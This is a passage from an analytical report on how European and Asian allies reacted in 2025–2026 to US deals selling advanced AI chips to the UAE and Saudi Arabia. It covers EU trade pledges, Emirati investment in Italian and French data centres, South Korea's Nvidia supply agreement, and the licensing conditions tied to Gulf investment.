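The hardest question to settle is whether the Gulf deals themselves made allies doubt the United States, because the administration gave them several other reasons for doubt in the same months. Geoff Gertz of CNAS thought that its trade policy had already led partners to wonder whether the United States could be trusted. He also pointed to its reversal over the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip whose sale to China it first barred and then allowed. An ally that had restricted its own exports to China at American request had more reason to resent that decision than a sale to Abu Dhabi. If such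 an ally became less cooperative in late 2025, that alone would not show that the Gulf deals were the cause.

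## Europe's response, May to December 2025

European officials hardly mentioned the Gulf deals in public, although allied officials could have settled part of the argument by citing them when explaining their own decisions. The European Commission and European governments appear to have made no formal protest in 2025. Within a week of Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, Italian and French ministers attended the launch of AI projects with Emirati investors.

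### Relief about the caps, silence about the Gulf

In mid-May, European officials welcomed the end of the US caps on AI chip exports. "We welcome the US decision to repeal this rule," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told *Politico*, according to Fakti's *Big win for Europe! US lifts restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025). Bogdan Klich, who headed the Polish embassy in Washington, thanked the administration and called Poland "a trusted ally", Polish Radio reported. Neither man mentioned the Gulf. That means little by itself, because both spoke before the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May, but European officials' silence in the following weeks needs more explanation.

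In January, the Commission objected to US caps on chip exports on the day they were announced. But that administration had only a week left in office, and the caps divided the EU's own members. With the Gulf deals, ministers could not point to anything a European buyer had lost.

The EU was also trying to limit American tariffs. On 28 May Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in Dubai that he was talking to his US counterparts every other day, according to Reuters' *EU discussing steel, chip, plane cooperation with US, trade chief says* (2025). The two sides were discussing cooperation on semiconductors, among other fields. Šefčovič was in Dubai to launch free trade talks with the UAE.

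Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Sheikh Mohamed had agreed to those talks on 10 April, according to CDE Almería's *EU and UAE launch free trade talks*, so the Gulf deals did not prompt them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union and United Arab Emirates launched negotiations on Free Trade Agreement* lists AI among the areas where an agreement could lead to cooperation. The Commission therefore had reasons not to offend either Washington or Abu Dhabi.

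European governments' silence suggests that none thought the deals worth an open quarrel. Ministers may have approved of them, been indifferent or complained in private, and a remark to an Estonian or Lithuanian newspaper could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. The silence also doesn't support the claim that the deals made allies less cooperative, since any officials who felt that way did not say so.

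### What analysts saw

European analysts were blunter. In *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Tobias Feakin wrote that allies "may bristle at what looks like a double standard". The Biden administration had pressed many of them to join its semiconductor controls, and now the Gulf was getting the most advanced hardware with few conditions. He thought access now depended on strategic loyalty and, often, the ability to pay, rather than on shared values. *Bargaining Chips*, published by the Egmont Institute in Brussels, likewise argues that "those who pay, gain access", provided buyers do not use Huawei's latest chips.

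Feakin predicted an allied reaction but cited no allied official who had expressed it. He also attributed the whole reported quota of 500,000 chips a year to G42, whose reported share was one fifth of that. Neither commentary shows that a larger investment secured more chips. Both are better evidence of how the deals looked from London and Brussels than of how Washington set the quantities.

Philipp Dienstbier, who ran the Gulf programme of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, drew a different lesson for Europe. The foundation is close to the party of Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. In *Scheckbücher und Schmeicheleien* ("Chequebooks and Flattery"), Dienstbier (2025) argued that Europe and the Gulf states depended on the United States in similar ways. Both needed its security guarantees, its AI chips and Trump's goodwill for their regional plans, but the Gulf rulers were getting what they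 wanted from him.

Dienstbier did not want Europe to copy everything the Gulf states did, and he had misgivings about the financial favours, the opaque agreements and a partnership built on personal affinity. But he thought Europe would achieve more by showing goodwill, even towards controversial proposals, while keeping its own aims, than by criticising Trump on principle. He also recommended closer cooperation with the Gulf. His advice in effect supported the silence that European governments were keeping, though there is no sign that it influenced them.

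American commentators paid more attention to the difference in scale. Just Security wrote that the plans for the UAE threw "a harsh light" on Europe's failure to build AI infrastructure of comparable size. Britain was still considering "AI growth zones", areas with faster permits and better access to power. When NVIDIA described its French projects that year, it said that Scaleway, a French firm, had the largest computing capacity of any European cloud company. Scaleway had "more than a thousand" NVIDIA chips, compared with 18,000 in Humain's first order.

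That comparison leaves out the European data centres of American cloud companies and publicly owned machines such as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Even so, Europe's own cloud industry was very small beside the Gulf plans. Washington had not caused this gap, since ten EU members, including France and Germany, had never faced a limit on chips and still had not built anything like the Abu Dhabi campus. They lacked capital, electricity and fast permits, and the UAE could supply the capital.

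### Emirati money in Italy and France

On 16 May, the day after the Abu Dhabi announcement, G42 and the Italian AI company iGenius, later renamed Domyn, presented a joint project in Milan. Their release, *G42 and iGenius join forces to deploy Europe's largest AI compute cluster* (Domyn, 2025), describes a supercomputer called Colosseum with "thousands" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. G42 was the lead financier of the first phase, and its subsidiary Core42 was to operate a planned expansion across Europe.

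Adolfo Urso, Italy's industry minister, attended and called the agreement "a decisive step forward" in relations with the UAE. Zawya's *UAE partners with Italian startup for AI supercomputer* puts the cost at $1 billion over five years and says the project was part of the $40 billion investment the UAE pledged to Italy in February.

The French project was much larger. On 19 May the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a joint venture to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. Éric Lombard, the finance minister, witnessed the signing. According to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025), construction would begin in the second half of 2026 and the campus would be operating by 2028. France offered nuclear power from the state-owned utility EDF and a grid operator with a faster procedure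 for connecting large customers.

The campus also had its origins in February, when President Emmanuel Macron and Sheikh Mohamed backed AI cooperation at the Paris summit. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX, Nvidia to build Europe's largest AI campus* (2025) traces it to an Emirati commitment of up to €50 billion for French data centres. France and Italy had sought Emirati money three months before Trump's trip, so they were not imitating him. They were promised the money even though they had no chips to offer in return.

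In June 2026 the partners raised their goal to 3 gigawatts across France, and Macron celebrated, saying "MGX chooses France" (The National, *MGX chooses France, Emmanuel Macron says amid AI deal*, 2026). The venture's president, Thibaud Desfossés, was aware of the worry that the benefits might not stay in the country. He said every gigawatt should "compound value in France, not simply flow through it" (Gulf Today, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France*, 2026).

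The partners in both countries described their projects as "sovereign". Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, said the campus strengthened "our technological sovereignty", although its owners included an Abu Dhabi fund and its chips would come from an American company. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that technology companies now sell sovereignty as a product and so get to define it. They also note that France looked for sovereignty beyond its traditional Western alliances, in the UAE and India.

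### Could Europe still complain in the name of values?

Europeans can accept these projects and still raise some objections to the Gulf deals without hypocrisy. Taking an autocracy's money is different from putting chips on its territory, as Anthropic's search for Gulf investment also illustrated. A data centre near Paris is subject to French courts, French inspectors and EU law, whoever paid for it, while one in Abu Dhabi is subject to the Emirati government.

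The projects do undermine the broader complaint that democracies should choose one another as partners in AI. The French state, through Bpifrance, chose an investment fund controlled by the government of Abu Dhabi as a co-owner of its flagship campus. Italy welcomed G42, the company whose reported chip quota had alarmed critics in Washington, as a financier. After that, the two governments could hardly tell the United States that the Emirati political system ruled out a partnership. They could still have objected on grounds of location, quantity or security, but Americans were already arguing about those issues among themselves.

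The weakness does not affect all European countries equally. France and Italy had both been in the diffusion rule's top tier. Poland and the Baltic states had not, and they had no part in either project. Their complaint in January had been more about loyalty than democracy. They could still have asked how much loyalty mattered if the UAE could get so many chips without a defence treaty, but the end of the caps had just given them what they had asked for.

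### The $40 billion chip pledge

The EU made its own chip deal with Trump as part of a tariff agreement. On 28 July, the day after von der Leyen and Trump settled its outline, the Commission announced that the EU would buy €40 billion of American AI chips, according to Akin's *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025). Von der Leyen argued that the chips would power European AI and reinforce America's technological lead.

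The written version, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), followed on 21 August. Under it, the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. The change from euros to dollars lowered the minimum by about $6 billion. The EU also plans to work with the United States on adopting security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", which the South China Morning Post reads as a euphemism for China. Once those requirements are in place, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports. GMF's *Trade Explainer* notes that the July announcement included less about protecting the chips.

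Pablo Chavez, who had earlier urged Trump to promote Poland and the Baltic states to the top tier, found little substance in the EU's $40 billion chip pledge. He pointed out in CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* that the EU had not said who would buy the chips, how many or when. The chip pledge also has no end date, whereas the EU's pledge to buy American energy runs to 2028.

Chavez also looked at whether the EU had money to buy chips. Two programmes might buy them: "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. He put their combined budgets at about $26 billion, much of it for buildings and running costs. The EU had not yet awarded any of the gigafactories.

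The five gigafactories together would hold about 500,000 chips, as many as the UAE was reportedly going to import every year. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the top of the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave for the Blackwell generation in 2024, they would cost $20 billion. No public project would account for the other half of the pledge. The EU could make up the difference by counting purchases by member states or private companies. But if the servers that Microsoft and Amazon install in Europe counted, the EU might meet its target through purchases that would have happened anyway.

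The pledge resembles the UAE's matching investment in being large, vague and attached to a political deal, but it is a different kind of promise:

| | EU, August 2025 | UAE, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Buy US AI chips | Invest in, build or finance US data centres |
| Size | At least $40 billion | At least as large and powerful as the UAE's own data centres |
| Location of the resulting computing power | Europe | United States |
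| Wording | "Intends to purchase" | "Committed" |
| Deadline | None | None |
| US undertaking on chips | To "endeavour to facilitate" exports after security alignment | Support for the campus, subject to export licences |

The EU agreed to buy goods that it would keep. The UAE has to pay for its chips and also help fund computing power in another country, and that contribution grows with what the UAE builds at home. On this comparison, the allies got easier terms. The closest European equivalent to the Gulf's investment pledges is elsewhere in the joint statement, which says that European companies "are expected to invest" another $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Saudi Arabia pledged the same amount, but the Commission cannot order companies to invest, and the statement does not connect the sum to chips.

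The statement makes American help with exports depend on security requirements, not on how many chips Europe buys. On a strict reading, then, Europe's access does not depend on investment, although the EU made all its promises together to get a 15% ceiling on most American tariffs.

The security clause is also odd because European companies could already buy the most powerful chips without a licence in August 2025, so there was little for the United States to "facilitate". The promise makes more sense if officials expected that European buyers might one day need permission. Chavez feared that the clause could bring back the diffusion rule's tiers under another name, with approvals for particular operators and sites, inspections and regular reports. He overstated the precedent by placing all EU countries in the middle tier, when ten had been in the top tier. But his concern is reasonable,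 because the United States promised only to try to facilitate chip sales, even after the EU met the requirements.

One clear advantage of the statement for Poland and the Baltic states was that it treated the EU as a single buyer, whereas the diffusion rule had put Poland and Germany in different tiers. Chavez doubted that access would be uniform in practice. Poland does not appear to have made a separate chip agreement with the United States in 2025. It continued to pursue large-scale computing at home, and in July 2026 the Polish government's *Polska Gigafabryka AI* set out plans for a national centre.

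The joint statement also helps test the prediction that allies would do less for the common effort against China once outsiders could buy their way in. Three months after the Gulf deals, the EU promised to align more closely with American technology security and to cooperate on export controls. This is only weak evidence against a rapid loss of cooperation, because the EU made the promise under the threat of higher tariffs and had not yet carried it out.

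An American decision about China gave Europeans a more direct reason to hold back. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license sales of some less powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In her contribution to CEPA's *Chip Challenge*, Elly Rostoum asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines to China if Washington was willing to sell export licences. She thought the message to the Dutch government and ASML was "you're on your own". Her argument is close to the one about the Gulf, except that the buyer was China, the country the allies' restrictions were supposed to constrain.

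### A threat to cut off chips

On 25 August, four days after the joint statement, Trump posted that unless countries removed "discriminatory" taxes and regulations on American technology companies, he would impose tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". The post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*, names no country. The EU had the best-known laws of the kind he described, and several of its members had digital taxes.

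Commission spokeswoman Paula Pinho replied the next day that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory in ways "consistent with our democratic values", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Although the dispute involved chips, the Commission appealed to democratic values to defend its own laws, not to question chip sales to Abu Dhabi.

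Just Security had warned in the spring that Europe should not count on unrestricted access to American chips. Trump's post confirmed the risk was real, though he did not carry out the threat in 2025. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* says such threats heightened fears around the world about whether countries could still govern the technology used on their own territory. Trump's threat concerned laws that American companies disliked, not diversion to China or investment, so a loyal and democratic ally could lose access over a law its parliament had passed.

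The United States later cut Europeans off from some American AI models, though not chips. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security. The European Commission replied that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*.

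### Should Europe and the Gulf work together?

In November 2025, ECFR argued that the United States and China could both deny others access to critical technologies, and that Europe and the Gulf states risked getting caught between them. It proposed that the two regions respond together. The Gulf had money, cheap energy and a useful location. Europe could offer a respected set of rules in the EU's AI Act, and its companies would make Gulf states less dependent on the two powers.

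ECFR presented Colosseum as a model, "on paper at least". The data would stay in Italy on trusted hardware, and only Italian and European authorities would have outside access. Where European companies used computing power in the Gulf, ECFR wanted the EU to insist on "data embassies", facilities there that would operate under European jurisdiction.

Both regions had faced American restrictions or the threat of them. Licensing had delayed Gulf projects since 2023, the diffusion rule had threatened 17 EU members with caps, and Trump's August post had raised the possibility of restrictions on the whole EU. But the proposal would protect Europe from the United States much less than ECFR suggests. Colosseum, the French campus and most of the large Gulf projects depend on Nvidia. Emirati money can pay for a European data centre when private investors will not, but the data centre would still need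 chips that Washington allows to be exported. A data embassy in Saudi Arabia would be even more exposed, because the kingdom needed American licences for its chips. ECFR underestimated this dependence when it described the Gulf states as having quickly gained permission to import hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The Commerce Department had only just confirmed the first approvals for G42 and Humain.

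The Gulf states were also unlikely to side with Europe against China. ECFR itself said they wanted to be a neutral hub where rival blocs could do business. Alibaba's cloud company had opened a second data centre in Dubai in October, and Saudi Arabia had signed agreements with several Chinese technology firms in September. Europe and the Gulf also disagreed over rights. The AI Act restricts real-time biometric surveillance of public places, and ECFR says Gulf states consider such surveillance essential to internal security. ECFR wanted the EU to defend its principles and the Gulf to adopt the European framework, but it did not explain why rulers who valued these tools would give them up.

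The EU nevertheless moved closer to the UAE. In December 2025, the month Washington launched its own technology coalition, Pax Silica, the EU and the UAE opened talks on a strategic partnership agreement alongside their trade negotiations. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint EU-UAE Statement on the Launch of the SPA Negotiations* (2025) includes AI among the areas for new cooperation. It mentions multilateralism and international law but not democracy or human rights. The EU normally asks for a human rights clause in such agreements, so the final agreement may contain one.

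## Responses in allied Asia, May to December 2025

The diffusion rule had split America's Asian and Pacific allies into different tiers, as it had its European allies. Japan, South Korea and Australia were in the top tier and never faced a cap, so the Gulf deals could hurt them only by making chips scarcer or US policy harder to predict. The Philippines and Thailand were in the middle tier and gained when the US dropped the caps in May. But less than two months later, US officials were planning to require a licence for AI chip exports to Thailand.

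South Korean officials and analysts talked mainly about supply, business and the reliability of US policy. They mentioned the Gulf deals less often, and treated them as a commercial matter rather than a question of democracy or fairness to allies.

### South Korean worries about supply and credibility

South Korea had some reason to regret the end of the caps. In January 2025 The Asia Business Daily, a Seoul business newspaper, ran the headline *US AI Chip Export Restrictions... A Boon for Korea's GPU Acquisition*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells as an AI accelerator.) The caps would have limited purchases by about 120 other countries, so exempt buyers such as South Korea would have faced less competition. In May the United States dropped the caps and backed very large Gulf orders, while Nvidia's newest chips were sold out for the rest of the year.

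Korean press coverage of the Gulf deals focused on what they meant for Korean companies. On 14 May, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's AI chip export controls could go either way for Korea* (2025) reported that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix might benefit, because they make the high-speed memory in Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators. The prospects for smaller Korean chip designers were more mixed. One of them, Rebellions, already supplied AI chips to the Saudi oil company Aramco, which had invested about $14 million in Rebellions, but American companies could now take more of that market.

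The newspaper described Trump as using chips to bargain for investment. The one expert it named, Kim Yang-pang of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, was more concerned about the next policy change. He thought Trump had dropped the diffusion rule largely to erase his predecessor's work, and he expected the rules to become stricter again.

In August the South Korean government raised its GPU supply problem with the White House. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, discussed GPUs with Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on AI Technology and Infrastructure Cooperation Ahead of Korea-US Summit*. The article groups the UAE with Japan as countries that were also seeking American cooperation or building their own chip industries. The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo, Chief of AI, Meets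 with White House Science and Technology* reported that Ha Jung-woo, President Lee Jae-myung's chief adviser on AI, also met Kratsios, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, attended. South Korean buyers did not need licences at the time, but their government evidently thought that good relations with Washington would still help them get chips.

The sharpest Korean criticism of US chip policy that summer concerned China. In September, Hyo-young Lee (2025), a fellow at the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, wrote in *Trump's AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* that it was "less clear than ever before" to allies whether Washington was credible enough to align with on export controls. The institute is registered in the US as an agent of a South Korean public research body, but the views were Lee's own.

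The immediate cause was the revenue-sharing deal on Nvidia's H20 sales to China, which suggested that the United States was willing to negotiate over export controls. Lee also complained of a "double standard" for American and foreign companies exporting to China. Just days after a friendly summit between the American and South Korean presidents, the US government had withdrawn a waiver that let Samsung and SK hynix equip their Chinese factories with American machinery without individual licences.

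Lee's argument is some of the better evidence that selling access can weaken a coalition, because it is about whether allies should keep following American controls. But a sale to China prompted it, as with Rostoum's argument about the Netherlands. Lee did not cite the Gulf deals, and South Korea would have had both complaints even without chip sales to the UAE.

Japan and Australia did not necessarily feel the same way. S&P Global (2025) examined what tighter US controls would mean for Asian allies, but it named both countries only as places where American companies might install chips and quoted nobody who spoke for either government. Japan had a commercial interest in the Gulf deals because SoftBank was a partner in Stargate UAE.

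### A draft rule for Thailand and Malaysia

On 4 July, seven weeks after Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Thailand and Malaysia. US officials suspected that smugglers were sending chips through the two countries to China. According to the Bloomberg report, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence, with two main concessions:

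- Companies based in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping without a licence for a few months after publication.
- Some exemptions would have protected supply chains, because many chipmakers send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging.

The department planned to issue the rule together with the formal repeal of the diffusion rule. The draft would have kept the licence requirement for China and for the more than 40 countries that the October 2023 rule covered, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Thailand, a treaty ally, would therefore have moved into the same legal position as the two Gulf states, but without an agreement comparable to the public support that the US president had given their orders. The draft did not specify the security conditions for American chips in foreign data centres, which was the issue that mattered most to the Gulf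 states.

The risk of smuggling gave the United States a reason for this requirement that was unrelated to investment. Chip shipments to Malaysia had surged, and prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with deceiving suppliers about the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. But Bloomberg's report gave specific evidence only for Malaysia, with no example of smuggling through Thailand.

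Spokesmen for Thailand and Malaysia did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the draft. When asked earlier about anti-smuggling controls, Thailand said it was waiting for details, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the technology industry needed clear and consistent policies.

Ten days later, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, the head of Thailand's Board of Investment, gave a fuller official response in The Nation's *US blocks AI chip access to China, warning sign for Thailand, Malaysia* (2025). He said it was unclear which chips the restrictions would cover and whether they would apply to all data centres in Thailand or only to Chinese-owned ones, so he could not judge the damage.

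Thai business leaders were calmer. Kriangkrai Thiennukul, chairman of the Federation of Thai Industries, saw no problem as long as companies used the chips in Thailand, and did not expect the rule to affect Amazon's large data-centre investments there. The head of WHA, an industrial developer, said its clients bought chips for their own use. But Matrix Choong, the Thai manager of the computer maker Advantech, warned of shortages in both countries unless they adopted safeguards that satisfied the United States.

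None of them mentioned the Gulf or argued that a treaty ally deserved better, an argument Polish and Estonian ministers had made in January. The difference may reflect Thailand's position between the United States and China. Its data-centre industry had both American and Chinese investors, and an appeal to loyalty would have invited questions about the Chinese ones.

On 14 July, the trade ministry of Malaysia, which is not a treaty ally, announced that the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips would immediately require a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) quoted the ministry as saying it would "not tolerate the misuse of Malaysia's jurisdiction for illicit trading activities".

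The legal duty was narrower than the announcement suggested. Exporters had to notify the authorities 30 days in advance if they knew or had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone would misuse the chips. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that the directive behind this duty was aimed at chips that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Smugglers were unlikely to report their own suspicions, but the directive let Malaysia prosecute them for failing to do so. It did not address Chinese companies that rented computing power in Malaysian data centres.

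The US government did not issue the draft in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) shows that in May 2026 BIS was still relying on its year-old promise not to enforce parts of the diffusion rule, so it had apparently not formally repealed the rule either. Thailand and Malaysia faced no licence requirement until November 2026, when BIS imposed one on them and three other countries.

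Bloomberg did not name the Philippines as a target of the draft, and Philippine buyers kept the freedom they had regained in May. The two middle-tier allies in Asia, Thailand and the Philippines, therefore had different interests by July, so Thai reactions are a poor guide to Philippine opinion.

### Nvidia's 260,000 chips for South Korea

South Korea got its large supply agreement on 31 October. During the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the government and four business groups would install more than 260,000 of its chips. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor would each use about 50,000 in "AI factories", data centres that would support their manufacturing and research. Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, would add more than 60,000. The government would install about 50,000 over several years, starting with 13,000.

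The company gave no total price and no delivery dates for most of the chips. The Korea Herald's *South Korea's AI test* (2025) put the completion date at 2030. If every chip were a B200, the plan would total about 600,000 H100-equivalents, 12 times the country cap. The figure may be lower because Naver and SK also planned to use the RTX PRO 6000, a less powerful chip.

| | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|
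| Chips | More than 260,000 by 2030 | 500,000 a year to 2027, as reported |
| Intended owners or users | Korean government and companies | Four-fifths for American companies, one-fifth for G42 |
| US licence | Not required in practice | Required |
| Investment promised for the chips | None announced | US data centres to match those in the UAE |

The UAE's reported quota for a single year was nearly twice South Korea's total of 260,000 chips. But the two countries' own organisations would get similar amounts, since G42's reported share was 300,000 chips by the end of 2027. South Korea has about five times as many people as the UAE, and its chips would arrive more slowly. Its total was still more than twice what Nvidia had pledged to either the United Kingdom (120,000 Blackwell chips) or Germany (100,000), according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea’s AI future with 260,000 Blackwell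 processors*.

South Korea was also negotiating with the United States over a $350 billion investment pledge, but the pledge was part of a tariff agreement. In September, its national security adviser said the country could not pay the sum in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's $900 Billion Funding Demands Face Korea, Japan Caution* (2025). Nvidia announced the chip plan a month later without mentioning the pledge.

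Besides money, South Korea offered Nvidia memory from Samsung and SK hynix that it could not easily replace, and a promising market in its factories for "physical AI", software that controls robots, vehicles and machinery. This was why Ha called the agreement "win-win" in an interview reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo* (2025). He also hoped that more chips at home would stop researchers from leaving for foreign companies.

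The plan did not fit the policy that Lutnick had described to Congress in June. He had said that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator", and that an approved American company also had to run the cloud. Naver is Korean, and Samsung and Hyundai wanted chips for their own use. Much of the plan would have been impossible if the United States had enforced Lutnick's condition, but it had no rule in place to do so. On this point, South Korea got better terms than Lutnick had offered allies in general.

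### Trump's remark and the first deliveries

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, Trump cast doubt on it. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 2 November, he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", according to Pakistan Today's *Trump says China, other countries can’t have Nvidia’s top AI chips*. He had also told reporters on Air Force One, when discussing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that "we don't give that chip to other people" (Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says Nvidia’s Blackwell AI chip not for ‘other people’* (2025)).

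Taken literally, this ruled out most of the Korean order. It also contradicted what his own officials were doing. The next day Microsoft said it had US licences to ship Nvidia chips, including the advanced GB300, to the UAE, as Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips* noted. The CBS question had been about China, so Trump may simply have phrased his answer too broadly. Jensen Huang had said that he told Trump about the Korean plan beforehand, according to Son, in *Trump, suddenly "Won't give NVIDIA's most advanced Blackwell chips outside the U.S."*

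South Korean newspapers treated the remark as a reason for caution. The Asia Business Daily asked whether it would affect supplies to allies, and The Korea Herald said in a 5 November editorial that the country's AI plans needed "alliance stability" as well as electricity and skilled workers. The government does not seem to have protested publicly. S&P Global's experts expressed similar caution later that month. Jennifer Hendrixson White, a former State Department official, described "a lot of confusion and anxiety" but "no actual policy changes yet". Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute expected any exemptions for allies to come with conditions tying their companies more closely to American security priorities.

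Officials in Seoul meanwhile went ahead with their plans for Nvidia chips. MLex's *South Korea discusses how to better utilize Nvidia AI-chip purchase deal* (2025) reported that on 27 November the science ministry held the first meeting of a working group on how to use the chips, with Samsung, Hyundai, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. On 1 December the ministry said that part of a 13,000-chip order had reached the country. The order was for about 10,000 Blackwell B200s, with the rest being H200s, an older type.

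Accounts differ on whether this order was part of the 260,000. The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* (2025) says it was separate, because the government had funded it from a supplementary budget in May. *Korea accepts 1st batch of Nvidia GPUs under large-scale AI infrastructure plan* (2025) counts it towards the total. Nvidia apparently does too, since its October announcement named 13,000 chips as the government's starting point. If the order was part of the total, the new agreement included chips that South Korea had already arranged to buy.

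In either case, Blackwell chips were entering South Korea a month after Trump said that other countries could not have them. The United States never turned his remark into a rule, but it never formally assured South Korea that he had not meant it. In June 2026 Bae was still pressing Huang to deliver the larger order of 260,000 chips without delay, according to Ko (2026), in *Bae Kyung-hoon meets Jensen Huang, pushes for 260,000 GPUs and AI factory*. By August, after the United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, Ha was warning that such controls could return at any time. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports that he concluded South Korea had to keep building its own AI.

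## October 2025 to March 2026: licences tied to investment, and a draft rule for every buyer

While South Korean and European buyers could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, the Gulf buyers whose plans Trump had announced in May waited months for permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the first chips for the UAE only after the UAE drew up specific plans to invest in the United States. By March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering a similar bargain for buyers everywhere, including treaty allies.

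### The wait for the first licences

The delay frustrated some Emirati officials and, according to Arabian Business, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes disagreement inside the administration. Before Trump's trip, officials had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, but the number then rose to as many as 500,000. Some officials thought the United States had received too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

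Bloomberg reported on 9 October that BIS had recently approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects in the UAE. All the licences went to American companies, including Oracle. A US official said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a "reciprocal amount" of investment in the United States, but would not give the value of either the chips or the investment.

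According to the same story, the UAE was to match chip shipments with investment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis", and the timing of later permits would depend partly on its investment plans. In May the White House had measured the UAE's matching commitment by the size and power of data centres. Matching only the value of the chips would cost less, because it leaves out buildings, cooling and power supply.

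This is the strongest evidence that the UAE's access depended on investment, although it comes from unnamed people. The condition also covered chips for American operators, so Oracle's licence depended on the UAE promising to invest.

Microsoft gave figures for its own share in a post about its UAE investments. In September it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, the predecessors of the H100, but it would ship the much newer GB300 instead. One GB300 equals about 12 A100s by the performance measure in US export rules, so the licences covered roughly 5,000 GB300s. Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licences.

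The Biden administration had issued some licences for the UAE towards the end of its term, so David Sacks overstated the contrast when he commented on the October approvals. He said Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas the previous one had "forced these countries into China's arms".

### Approval for G42 and Humain

The Gulf companies had to wait until 19 November, when the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* specifies that this limit applied to each company.

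The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so officials may still have been settling details when they announced the approvals. Hawkins's sources said the wider agreements with the two countries included terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the conditions on these chips. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and G42 had made its own commitments on Chinese suppliers in 2024.

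The November statement does not mention an approved American operator, although Lutnick had told Congress in June that one would be required.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington credited the approval to "sustained engagement between both governments" and linked it to Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent and part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

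### The Saudi memorandum

The approvals coincided with a visit to Washington by Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The two governments signed an AI memorandum of understanding. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

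On 19 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Saudi foreign minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan signed what appears to be the same agreement under another name, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. The State Department's summary, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, national capabilities and "high-value investments", but gives no number of chips.

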